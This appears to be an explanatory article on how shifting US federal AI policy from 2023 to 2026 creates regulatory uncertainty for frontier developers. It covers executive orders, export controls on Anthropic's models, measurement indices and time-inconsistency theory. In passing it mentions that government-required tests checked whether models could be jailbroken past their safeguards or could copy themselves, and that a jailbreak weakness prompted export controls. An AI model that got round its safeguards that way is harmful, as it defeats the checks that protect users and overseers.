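# Regulatory uncertainty from shifting national AI policy and its effect on frontier developers

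## Who makes AI policy in the United States, and how it changed from 2023 to 2026

Regulatory uncertainty is a company's inability to predict which rules will apply to it, when they will apply, what they will cover, how officials will enforce them and how long they will last. It matters to frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they make large, early investments that are hard to reverse. The US federal government imposed reporting duties on these companies in late 2023 and dropped them in early 2025. It then spent about a year promising not to hinder the industry, but by mid-2026 its officials were deciding which customers could use particular new models.

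In June 2026, an industry whose donors had backed Donald Trump in the hope of deregulation began asking his administration for formal rules. Executives at frontier developers told Politico that they found case-by-case oversight more damaging than anything Joe Biden's administration had proposed, according to The Next Web's retelling, *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). One unnamed executive called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime." PYMNTS quoted Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade body that represents leading AI companies, as wanting to avoid releases that depend on "an ad hoc process and a one-off license process." Some companies were afraid to lobby for clarity in case it led to export controls on them.

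Two events led to the complaints. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Later that month, at the White House's request, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to roughly 20 government-approved partners. Officially, the administration still opposed AI regulation. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a system of interventions in individual companies, with few published standards to guide the others.

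The reversal was less neat than it can sound. Politico's sources were mostly anonymous, and "the industry" covers people who never agreed with each other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted binding rules before the controls arrived. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), he responded to an executive order of 2 June by proposing mandatory outside testing and a government power to block high-risk deployments. The complaints also mix two grievances. One is stringency, or how much a rule demands. A company that cannot launch its product would suffer just as much from a ban announced a year ahead. The other grievance, which Lekas raised, is that nobody could tell what officials would demand next.

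### Frontier models and frontier developers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what any existing model can do. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, draft a contract and look for security holes. A model at the frontier one year is ordinary the next, so anyone who writes a rule for frontier models has to choose a measurable proxy for "most capable."

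The Biden administration used computing power to decide which AI models companies had to report. Its order of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" by its size (at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training) and its potential for serious harm, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Because applying that definition requires judgement, the order also set numerical thresholds for reporting, to be used until the Commerce Department wrote better ones. Companies had to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to report any single-site computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations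 per second.

The two main thresholds are related. A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the threshold. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so training would take some weeks. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a company could calculate it before buying any chips.

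Trump's order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines the models it covers by capability instead. A "covered frontier model" is one whose abilities in cyberattack and cyberdefence pass a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The threshold is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials share it with developers "as appropriate." In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the accompanying framework described covered models more loosely, as closed-source models (those kept on the developer's own servers) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They gave no clear account of what counts as state of the art. The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download.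 A capability test is arguably closer to what officials worry about than a count of operations, but a developer cannot work out alone whether its model qualifies and has to ask the government while still building it.

These companies' commitments last longer than the policies around them. Preparing and releasing a model takes months, and a data centre takes years to plan, power and build. A president serves four years, and control of Congress can change every two, when every House seat and about a third of the Senate are up for election. Democrats won both chambers in 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Biden's order lasted 448 days. A company that started planning a large cluster in the week he signed it, expecting to report the cluster to the Commerce Department, might well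 have found that the reporting requirement had ended before the cluster was running.

Federal AI policy can also change direction without an election. In March 2026, the Trump White House asked Congress not to create a new AI regulator. Twelve weeks later, under the same president, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models.

### The instruments of policy

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes again over a veto. It binds companies directly and lasts until Congress changes it, it expires or a court strikes it down. By the end of November 2026, Congress had drafts of legislation on the development of frontier models but had passed no statute. The most detailed draft, a 269-page text that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo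 two outside audits a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

An agency rule is a regulation that a department or agency writes under statutory authority, usually after publishing a proposal and taking comments. It has the force of law, but the agency decides how strictly to enforce it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended export controls to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the Trump administration then adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule.

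An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind companies only where Congress has already given the president some power over them. Biden's reporting requirements, for instance, relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about industry's role in national defence. A later president can revoke an order immediately, without anyone else's approval. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, as one of 78 actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). This ended the duty to share safety-test results, including whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), a weakness of this kind, called a "jailbreak," later triggered the controls on Anthropic.

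Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The Commerce Department usually sets them by published rule, but it can also notify a single company by letter that it needs a licence. This is called an "is-informed" letter, and it requires no public proposal or comment period. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

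A procurement decision is a choice about what the government buys, from whom and on what terms. Those terms bind only companies that want the government's business. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that requires national security agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools.

Voluntary agreements carry no legal penalty for breaking them. Under the June order's voluntary review process, developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia committed their companies to measures including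 internal controls and outside auditors. Cooperating in this way protects a company less than one might expect. Anthropic still received the letter after spending the weeks before Fable 5's launch testing its safeguards with the US government.

A state's laws bind companies that do business there, and frontier developers usually do business in every state. California, New York and Illinois have safety laws for frontier models. Congress can displace such laws, which lawyers call preemption, but a president cannot cancel them alone. Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), therefore puts pressure on the states. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws. It also had White House advisers draft a preemption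 proposal for Congress, which became the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Who uses them

Most of the decisions about frontier AI in 2026 came from the executive branch, and it is often hard to tell which part of it was in charge. Formally, Congress legislates, the president directs the agencies, the states fill gaps and the courts settle disputes. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company and Anthropic customer, sued over the June controls, arguing that they exceeded the government's powers.

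The June order makes the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly responsible for model review, and has them consult several other offices. One tech industry source, in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), questioned what expertise the Treasury had in finding and fixing security flaws. But Amazon's chief executive reportedly took his worries about Fable 5 to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, after which the Commerce Department issued the controls. OpenAI had much the same problem as Fable 5's developer in the same month but dealt with different officials, settling its restricted launch with two White House offices, one for science and technology policy and one for cybersecurity.

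Job titles are not a reliable guide to influence either. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the administration's leading advocate of a hands-off approach, lost his post as AI "czar" in March 2026. In The Week's *AI*, a digest of press comment from that May, the journalist Tina Nguyen attributes the White House's turn towards oversight to his departure, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, and new AI rules abroad. This is plausible, but Sacks was still talking to Trump that month, in the hours before the president called off the signing of an early version of the order.

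The government's specialists in testing frontier models work at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and was renamed again in autumn 2026. Leading developers were already letting CAISI test their models voluntarily before the June order, but under that order the NSA's director decides which models the review covers, and NIST has only a consulting role.

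### Turning points, October 2023 to November 2026

Trump's policy began as a strategy statement, the AI Action Plan, which the law firm Wiley summarised in *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders* (2025). The March 2026 framework went further by asking Congress for specific legislation, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) observes in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*. Eight of the eleven events below fall in the twelve months from December 2025.

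| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs an executive order with reporting duties for large models and clusters | Federal Register |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | White House |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House releases the AI Action Plan | *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders* |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | Federal Register |
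| 20 March 2026 | The White House sends Congress its legislative framework | CSET |
| 21 May 2026 | Trump cancels the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity | Axios |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs an order setting up voluntary pre-release review | White House |
| 12 to 30 June 2026 | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, eases them for Mythos 5 on 26 June, then lifts them | Lau and colleagues |
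| Early August 2026 | The White House completes the review framework and does not publish it | Axios |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and the heads of six companies sign the White House Accord | Lau and colleagues |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win majorities in the House and Senate | Lau and colleagues |

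## What regulatory uncertainty is and how it is measured

The number of policy changes is a poor measure of how uncertain companies are. Officials sometimes announce a change years ahead, and a rule can stay in place for years while the companies it covers expect it to end. A company's uncertainty depends on how well it can answer five questions.

- What will the rule say? A developer who read Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill in June 2026 could not tell which of its duties would survive in Congress.
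- When will it bind? On 22 July 2026, eleven days before EU duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start, EU leaders had signed a law postponing them but had not yet published it, so it had no force. The example comes from *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* (2026), by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry.
- Whom and what does it cover? The US threshold for covered frontier models is classified, so a developer has to ask.
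- How will officials enforce it? The Commerce Department wrote the AI Diffusion Rule under one president and declined to enforce it under the next.
- How long will it last? Biden's order had no expiry date, so nothing in it told companies how soon it would end.

The five questions cover only uncertainty about the rules themselves. A company may know exactly what an audit rule says and still not know whether the audit will delay its next model by a week or by three months. In *The Interrelationship of Regulatory Uncertainty and Coalition Formation Within Marketing Channels*, a study of US drug manufacturers, McNeeley distinguished uncertainty about the state of regulation, uncertainty about its effect on the company and uncertainty about how to respond. McNeeley also found that different departments perceived different types and amounts of uncertainty, so a developer's lawyers and engineers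 might well give different answers about the same rule.

### What it is not

Regulatory uncertainty is different from both stringency and the cost of complying with many different rules. If California, New York and Illinois each required a different safety report and had all promised to change nothing for ten years, a developer would need more lawyers but would know which rules it had to follow. The developer faces uncertainty when it cannot tell whether Congress will override the state laws.

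Official discretion, the power to decide case by case, is a common cause of regulatory uncertainty but not the same thing. An official who has treated two hundred similar applications alike is fairly predictable, but a statute that leaves officials no discretion can still create uncertainty if the legislature may repeal it next month.

Three invented cases show how a policy's strictness can differ from its uncertainty. In the first, a country passes a strict law that requires anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to have a licence and two outside audits a year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2028, runs for ten years, and sets a fixed daily fine for violations. In the second, a government invites developers to submit models for a voluntary two-week test, but officials keep the selection criteria secret and sometimes ask a company to delay a launch. The third is the same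 strict law as in the first case, but legislators have already postponed its start date twice and are debating another delay.

| Can the developer predict... | Strict law, fixed dates | Voluntary test, secret criteria | Strict law, moving date |
|---|---|---|---|
| what the rule will say? | Yes | Only the length of the test | Mostly, but a postponement may bring amendments |
| when it will bind? | Yes | No, a request may come before any launch | No |
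| whom and what it covers? | Yes | No | Yes |
| how officials will enforce it? | Largely | No, refusal may have unofficial consequences | Largely |
| how long it will last? | Yes, barring repeal | No | Doubtful, since legislators keep reopening it |

The strict law with fixed dates is by far the most demanding and the easiest to predict. The voluntary test formally requires almost nothing, yet a developer can answer hardly any of the questions about it. In the third case, each postponement saves companies some money, which makes the law less demanding but also less predictable.

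The voluntary test also shows a limit of the definition, since unpredictability has to be considered together with what a company stands to lose. If officials never asked for more than a day's delay, developers could be very uncertain about the scheme and not care.

### Known and unknown odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds or can estimate them, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for estimating them. Economists call the latter Knightian uncertainty. "Regulatory uncertainty" is a looser term that covers both.

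AI policy involves both risk and uncertainty in Knight's sense. Congressional elections are close to risk, because there are polls and a long record of midterms in which the president's party lost seats. In 2025 a company could put a defensible probability on Democrats winning the House. In May 2026 a forecaster could also have named a probability that the Commerce Department would bar all foreign nationals from using a newly launched commercial model, but had no clear record to base it on. The estimate would have depended heavily on whether the forecaster counted earlier export-control letters to chip companies as precedents.

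Many statisticians would object that any belief can be expressed as a probability, and that Knight's distinction is therefore about how much evidence supports the number. Very little evidence supports a forecast of an executive decision about a single model, so Knightian uncertainty describes such decisions better than risk does. Frontier developers complained about these decisions most in 2026. Risk better describes elections and, to a lesser extent, a bill's chances in Congress.

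People tend to prefer known odds to unknown ones. Offered a bet on drawing a red ball, most choose an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Executives who shared this preference might accept a tougher rule if it were settled. The complaints from June 2026 fit that idea, but they are too few and mostly too anonymous to establish it.

### The Economic Policy Uncertainty index

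The standard measure of policy uncertainty comes from *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016). It is based on a monthly search of ten large US newspapers for articles that contain at least one term from each of three groups. The first group is "uncertain" and "uncertainty," the second is "economic" and "economy," and the third is a set of policy terms: "Congress," "deficit," "Federal Reserve," "legislation," "regulation" and "White House," with close variants.

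The counts then go through four steps:

1. Divide each newspaper's monthly count by all the articles it published that month, because papers grow and shrink.
2. Divide the result by that newspaper's own standard deviation over 1985 to 2009, so that a paper whose coverage swings widely does not dominate.
3. Average across the ten newspapers.
4. Rescale, so that the average for 1985 to 2009 is 100.

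In an invented example with two newspapers, suppose one prints 5,000 articles in a month and 25 of them (0.5%) qualify. If the paper's standard deviation is 0.2 percentage points, its score is 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. The other paper scores 1.5, so the average is 2.0. If the average over the base period was 1.6, the index for the month is 100 × 2.0 ÷ 1.6 = 125.

The index originally had two more components, which Baker, Bloom and Davis described in the 2012 version of *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*. One was the dollar value of federal tax provisions due to expire over the next ten years. Congress routinely renews such provisions at the last minute, so the economists gave distant expiries very little weight. A provision expiring in T months has a weight of 0.5^((T+1)/12), so one worth $10 billion counts as $5 billion with 11 months left and $2.5 billion with 23 months left.

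The other component was disagreement among professional forecasters about consumer prices and government purchases a year ahead, measured by the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of their forecasts. News coverage had half the weight in the combined index, and tax expiries, disagreement about prices and disagreement about purchases had a sixth each. The 2016 article kept only the newspaper component, which is easier to extend to other countries and earlier decades.

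Baker and colleagues checked their word counts against human readings. University of Chicago students, using a 65-page guide, read 12,009 articles and judged whether each one discussed uncertainty about economic policy. The researchers used these judgements to choose the policy terms, picking the combination that produced the fewest errors out of about 32,000 tested. An index built from the students' readings had a good correlation, 0.86, with the computer-generated index, quarter by quarter from 1985 to 2012. However, the students read only articles that already mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, so the comparison mainly tests the policy terms.

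The newspapers' political slant seems to matter little, since versions of the index built from the five most Republican and the five most Democratic newspapers had a correlation of 0.92. The index also had a correlation of 0.58 with the VIX, a measure of expected stock-market volatility, and 0.54 with mentions of policy uncertainty in the Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's regular summary of what businesses tell it.

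### What the index would miss in AI policy

AI is a small part of what the index covers. Fiscal policy is the largest source of the uncertainty it records, and AI is not among the 11 policy categories that Baker and colleagues track separately. The three-part version, which they publish through the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis as *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for United States*, stood at 205 in December 2025, about 267 in March 2026 and 212 in April, all more than double the 1985–2009 average. These values do not show how much of the uncertainty, if any, came from AI.

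The index also depends on the words journalists choose. Newspapers published more than 8,000 articles about the federal shutdowns of 1995 and 1996, but under 2% of them mentioned uncertainty, and the index shows no large spike. Something similar could happen with a dispute over an AI model, because an article that called the June 2026 export controls chaotic but never used the word "uncertain" would not count. The list of policy terms also omits "Commerce Department" and "export controls."

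A monthly total also cannot show which of the five questions companies are unable to answer. The students' readings partly separate them. Of the articles that discussed policy uncertainty, 68% concerned what policy would be or when it would come, 47% concerned its economic effects and 10% concerned who would decide. But there were no separate categories for coverage, enforcement or duration. Only 5% of the articles were mainly about uncertainty falling, so a rule that settled companies' doubts might be hard to detect in the total.

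The components that the economists dropped would not help much. Counting expiries works for laws with end dates, but executive orders rarely have them, so Biden's order would have added nothing to the count in its last week. Forecaster disagreement is more promising, but measuring it would require a regular panel of people predicting AI rules rather than consumer prices.

### Measures specific to AI

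No index or survey published in 2025 or 2026 soundly measures uncertainty about AI regulation. The nearest attempts measure something adjacent.

Reyes (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, adapted the newspaper method to AI. Reyes started with 34,187 articles that a news database had tagged as about artificial intelligence, and kept those from major US, British and European outlets that also contained an economic term and an uncertainty term. Articles did not need to contain a policy term. The monthly index runs from January 2016 to April 2025 and has a correlation of only 0.2 with the Economic Policy Uncertainty index. In ESCoE's *Why uncertainty about artificial intelligence matters for the economy*, Reyes describes the uncertainty as being about how fast the technology will advance and whom it will affect, rather than about government policy.

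Policy still affects the index, which rose sharply after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, after Biden's executive order that October, and in January 2025. Reyes read the articles behind the last rise and attributes it to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. But Trump revoked Biden's order in the same month, and a monthly figure cannot separate the two. The index also counts the word "risk" as a sign of uncertainty, so it can include confident warnings about job losses.

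Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risks from 2016 to 2025. Software sorted the articles into recurring topics, which Shen matched to a standard list of AI harms to produce four daily measures of news coverage. Only the measure labelled "misinformation" was reliably related to share returns. Despite its label, it peaked around policy news such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, US executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen infers that a rise in this measure indicates greater regulatory clarity.

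According to Reyes, a major executive order raises uncertainty, while Shen holds that such orders tend to reduce it. Both could be partly right. Biden's order specified what developers had to report and at what size of model, but developers still had to guess how strictly officials would enforce it and whether it would survive the next election. A single number combines these effects, and neither author measured them separately, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

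One older index specifically targets AI policy. Romih, Dajčman and Baruca, in *Na kabelskih novicah temelječ indeks negotovosti umetnointeligenčne politike* ("A cable-news index of AI policy uncertainty"), measured screen time on CNN, Fox and MSNBC when captions mentioned AI, policy and uncertainty close together. Their data run from January 2022 to May 2024 and peak in May 2023, at about 31.5 minutes for the month. However, the index counts "risk" and "stress" as uncertainty terms and "security" as a policy term. Politicians and the media were warning most about AI's dangers in May 2023, so the peak may reflect alarm about the technology more than doubt about the rules.

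Surveys ask companies directly about regulatory uncertainty, but so far they have not focused on frontier developers. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, according to AI Council at BCCI, 53.61% of EU firms that had considered AI but did not use it gave unclear legal consequences as a reason, up from 52.52% in 2024. Firms that had considered it made up only 11.1% of those in scope, so about 6% of all firms with ten or more staff gave this reason. These firms are potential users of AI, and some may have chosen this answer because they did not understand a law that had been settled for years.

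Researchers have made more progress in measuring uncertainty about climate policy. In *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026) built a newspaper index specific to climate policy, which spikes at presidential announcements, congressional debates and regulatory disputes. Basaglia, Berestycki and colleagues, in *Climate Policy Uncertainty and Firms' and Investors' Behavior*, added sub-indices for the direction of the uncertainty. Similar sub-indices for AI would help distinguish a company worried about a tougher rule from one worried that a rule it has already paid to follow will disappear.

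The tools for an AI version exist. *RAUI*, by Ghomi and Hurtado at Spain's central bank, describes a method that searches newspapers by meaning instead of by keyword and uses a language model to score the uncertainty in each article. They tried it on ten topics in Spanish newspapers. A researcher could have the model score each of the five questions separately and check its scores against human readers, as Baker and colleagues did. Newspapers would still contain little about secret criteria or private requests to delay a launch. Researchers would have to ask developers about those, and companies that were afraid even to lobby for clarity in June 2026 might not answer frankly.

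## Why presidential AI policy is easily reversed

The fewer people who must agree to undo a policy, the less a company can rely on it. Political scientists call these people "veto players", a term from George Tsebelis. A president can cancel an executive order alone but needs both chambers of Congress to repeal a statute. Federal policy on frontier AI since 2023 has come almost entirely from presidents and their appointees, so a new president, or the same president with new advisers, can change it.

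### What it takes to undo each instrument

| Instrument | What undoing it takes | Example in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Majorities in the House and Senate (in practice usually 60 of 100 senators) and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers without it | None yet for frontier models |
| Agency rule | A published proposal, public comment, and reasons that will survive a lawsuit | The AI Diffusion Rule, though export rules skip most of these steps |
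| Executive order | The president's signature | Biden's order 14110 |
| Presidential memorandum | The president's signature, sometimes without publication | Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 |
| Voluntary accord | Nothing, since any party can stop complying | The White House Accord |

The hurdles that make a statute hard to repeal also make it hard to pass. Democrats will have 56 senators in January 2027, four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill and much further from the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Any AI statute before 2029 will therefore need some Republican votes and, almost certainly, Trump's signature.

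Agency rules normally take months or years to repeal. In order 14179 of 23 January 2025, Trump told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind everything they had done under Biden's order that conflicted with his own policy, or at least propose to (Federal Register, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Where they could not finish immediately, they were to grant every available exemption until they did. A rule can therefore lose most of its force well before the agency repeals it. Export-control rules are even easier to reverse, because Congress exempted them from the usual comment procedure and much of the usual court review.

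An executive order and a presidential memorandum have much the same legal force. The memorandum ranks lower because presidents generally have to publish orders in the Federal Register but not memoranda. A company may therefore learn of a change made by memorandum late or only in part.

Presidential orders and memoranda give a company little protection even while they stand. Order 14179, the June 2026 order on frontier models and Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security all end with the same standard clause, under which they create no right enforceable in court against the government. A developer that plans around a president's order therefore cannot sue under it if officials depart from it.

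### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Ease of reversal matters more because governments often want to reverse themselves. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why this happens even when a government means well and its goals stay fixed. One of their examples was a flood plain where the government wants nobody to live. It announces that it will not build flood defences, but if people build houses there anyway, its best choice is then to protect them. People can foresee this, so they build. Economists call this problem time inconsistency: a policy that is best to announce now is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. A credible commitment is a promise that the government has made too difficult or too damaging for itself to break.

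In an invented AI version, a developer is deciding whether to spend $10 billion on a data centre that would have no other use, and the government promises to let it sell any model it trains there. If officials keep the promise, the developer takes in $15 billion, a profit of $5 billion, and the public gets benefits worth $8 billion. If they restrict the model once it exists, the developer takes in only $7 billion and loses $3 billion, but the public's benefit rises to $9 billion because the restricted model is safer. If the data centre isn't built, neither the developer nor the public gains anything.

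Once the data centre is running, the government restricts the model because doing so raises the public's benefit from $8 billion to $9 billion. The developer expects this and doesn't build, so the public gets nothing. If the government had been unable to change its mind, the developer would have built and the public would have received $8 billion.

In practice, a developer will be unsure whether officials will keep their promises. If it puts the probability of a restriction at *p*, its expected profit in billions of dollars is 5(1 − *p*) − 3*p*, or 5 − 8*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 0.625. If a statute would lower *p* to 0.1 and a speech would leave it at 0.5, the expected profit is $4.2 billion with the statute and $1 billion with the speech. The developer would build in either case, so continued building is poor evidence that companies believe officials' promises.

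Time inconsistency only partly explains the changes in American AI policy. In Kydland and Prescott's model, the same government stays in power and breaks its promise without having learned anything new. In the United States, a president with different views took office in January 2025. In spring 2026, officials learned that Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit serious software flaws, which might have changed any government's mind. The June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 fit the theory most closely, since Anthropic had already paid to train the model and a restriction could no longer discourage it from doing so. But even then, officials were reacting to a newly reported weakness.

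### Reversal after an election

Biden's order had required developers to tell the Commerce Department about their planned training runs, how they protected their model weights, and what their own testers found when they tried to make a model help with biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities or copy itself. Because the order imposed these duties under the Defense Production Act rather than a separate law, Trump could end them without Congress.

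Companies had plenty of warning that the order would be revoked. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) presented the revocation as a promise kept, and Government Technology, a trade publication, reported that observers had expected it before Trump took office. During the 2024 campaign, a developer could have assumed that the order was about as likely to end in January 2025 as Trump was to win.

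In Executive Order 14179, Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to write a plan to achieve it. The White House released the AI Action Plan on 23 July. For six months, developers knew that the old policy was gone but had little more than a statement of purpose to indicate what would replace it.

The plan identified more than 90 federal actions, by CIO Dive's count. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes its three "pillars" (faster innovation, more infrastructure and international AI diplomacy) and the three executive orders Trump signed to accompany it. One order dealt with permits for data centres, another with exports of American AI technology, and the third barred the government from using models with what Trump considered ideological bias. The plan only listed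 intentions, but the orders bound federal agencies, and the one on bias could affect developers through the government's terms for buying models.

Trump took much longer to replace Biden's policy on AI in defence and intelligence. Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, and Trump left it in force for more than sixteen months after taking office. On 5 June 2026 he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced it in one sentence. He could have done this on any day of his presidency, and suppliers had no obvious way to predict when he would.

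Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the new memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The memorandum is more lenient toward agencies that want to use AI, but in some ways stricter toward the companies that supply it. Agencies must ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no supplier can disable a system the military or intelligence services depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with repeat offenders, with exceptions lasting at most a year. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days and an annual review of agencies' guidance. A developer selling to the Pentagon therefore has to expect the terms to change regularly, and may not be allowed to read all of them.

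One part of Biden's policy, the testing of AI models, survived. CAISI lost its first director soon after Trump's inauguration but kept testing models. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reported that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and had new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements were voluntary, yet the testing outlasted the mandatory reporting duties. The ranking of instruments measures how hard a policy is to undo, and an arrangement near the bottom can still last for years if nobody with power over it objects. Neither the companies nor the new administration seems to have minded the testing enough to stop it.

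### Reversal within one administration

Policy can also change between elections, at less predictable times. The changes in the spring of 2026 began when David Sacks left his day-to-day role as AI adviser. Reuters reported that on 26 March he announced he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, a temporary status with a legal limit on days worked, and would become co-chair of the president's science and technology council.

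The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, became more influential at about the same time. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that banks had warned him that advanced models might endanger the systems they use to send each other money. In April he and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos. The same month, he and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, held talks with Dario Amodei that the White House called productive, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a turf clash between Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who Bessent thought was moving too slowly.

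By early May the administration was preparing an order on reviewing frontier models before release. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that models might have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, so his comparison suggested a licensing requirement.

On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of five companies to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying in. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, trace the decision to a call that morning from Sacks, who had left his post eight weeks earlier. Sacks reportedly passed on industry worries that a voluntary system could turn into licensing and cause the United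 States to lose its lead over China. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the order. Trump told reporters he had disliked parts of the text and did not want to get in the way of the American lead.

Accounts differ on how demanding the cancelled order was. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, refers to a "brief flirtation" with licensing, and some coverage before the signing implied that review would be compulsory. But Frazier and Rozenshtein quote a leaked draft in which participation was voluntary and a separate clause disclaimed any mandatory licence. CSIS itself accepts that this draft proposed only voluntary sharing. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes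 the order Trump eventually signed as nearly identical to the leaked text. Hassett's remark probably contributed a good deal to the belief that the draft was mandatory. Unless Trump was considering a different version on 21 May, he turned down a voluntary scheme.

He signed a slightly weaker version in private on 2 June. The main change cut the government's early access to covered frontier models from up to 90 days to up to 30. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the scheme and set the classified threshold for covered models. It also let developers work with officials to choose which partners would get a covered model early.

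In less than two weeks, developers saw an expected order canceled and then nearly the same one issued. They learned that a former official could stop a policy on the morning of its signing, after weeks of preparation. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that Congress will have to provide stability for as long as phone calls can sway this president.

The licensing disclaimer in the June order also covers less than a developer might assume. It applies only to "this section" of the order, so it prevents officials from using the review scheme as authority for a compulsory licence, but doesn't stop them from blocking models under other powers. Another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used that power against Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's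 AI power center* (2026) described the move as "effectively creating a licensing regime".

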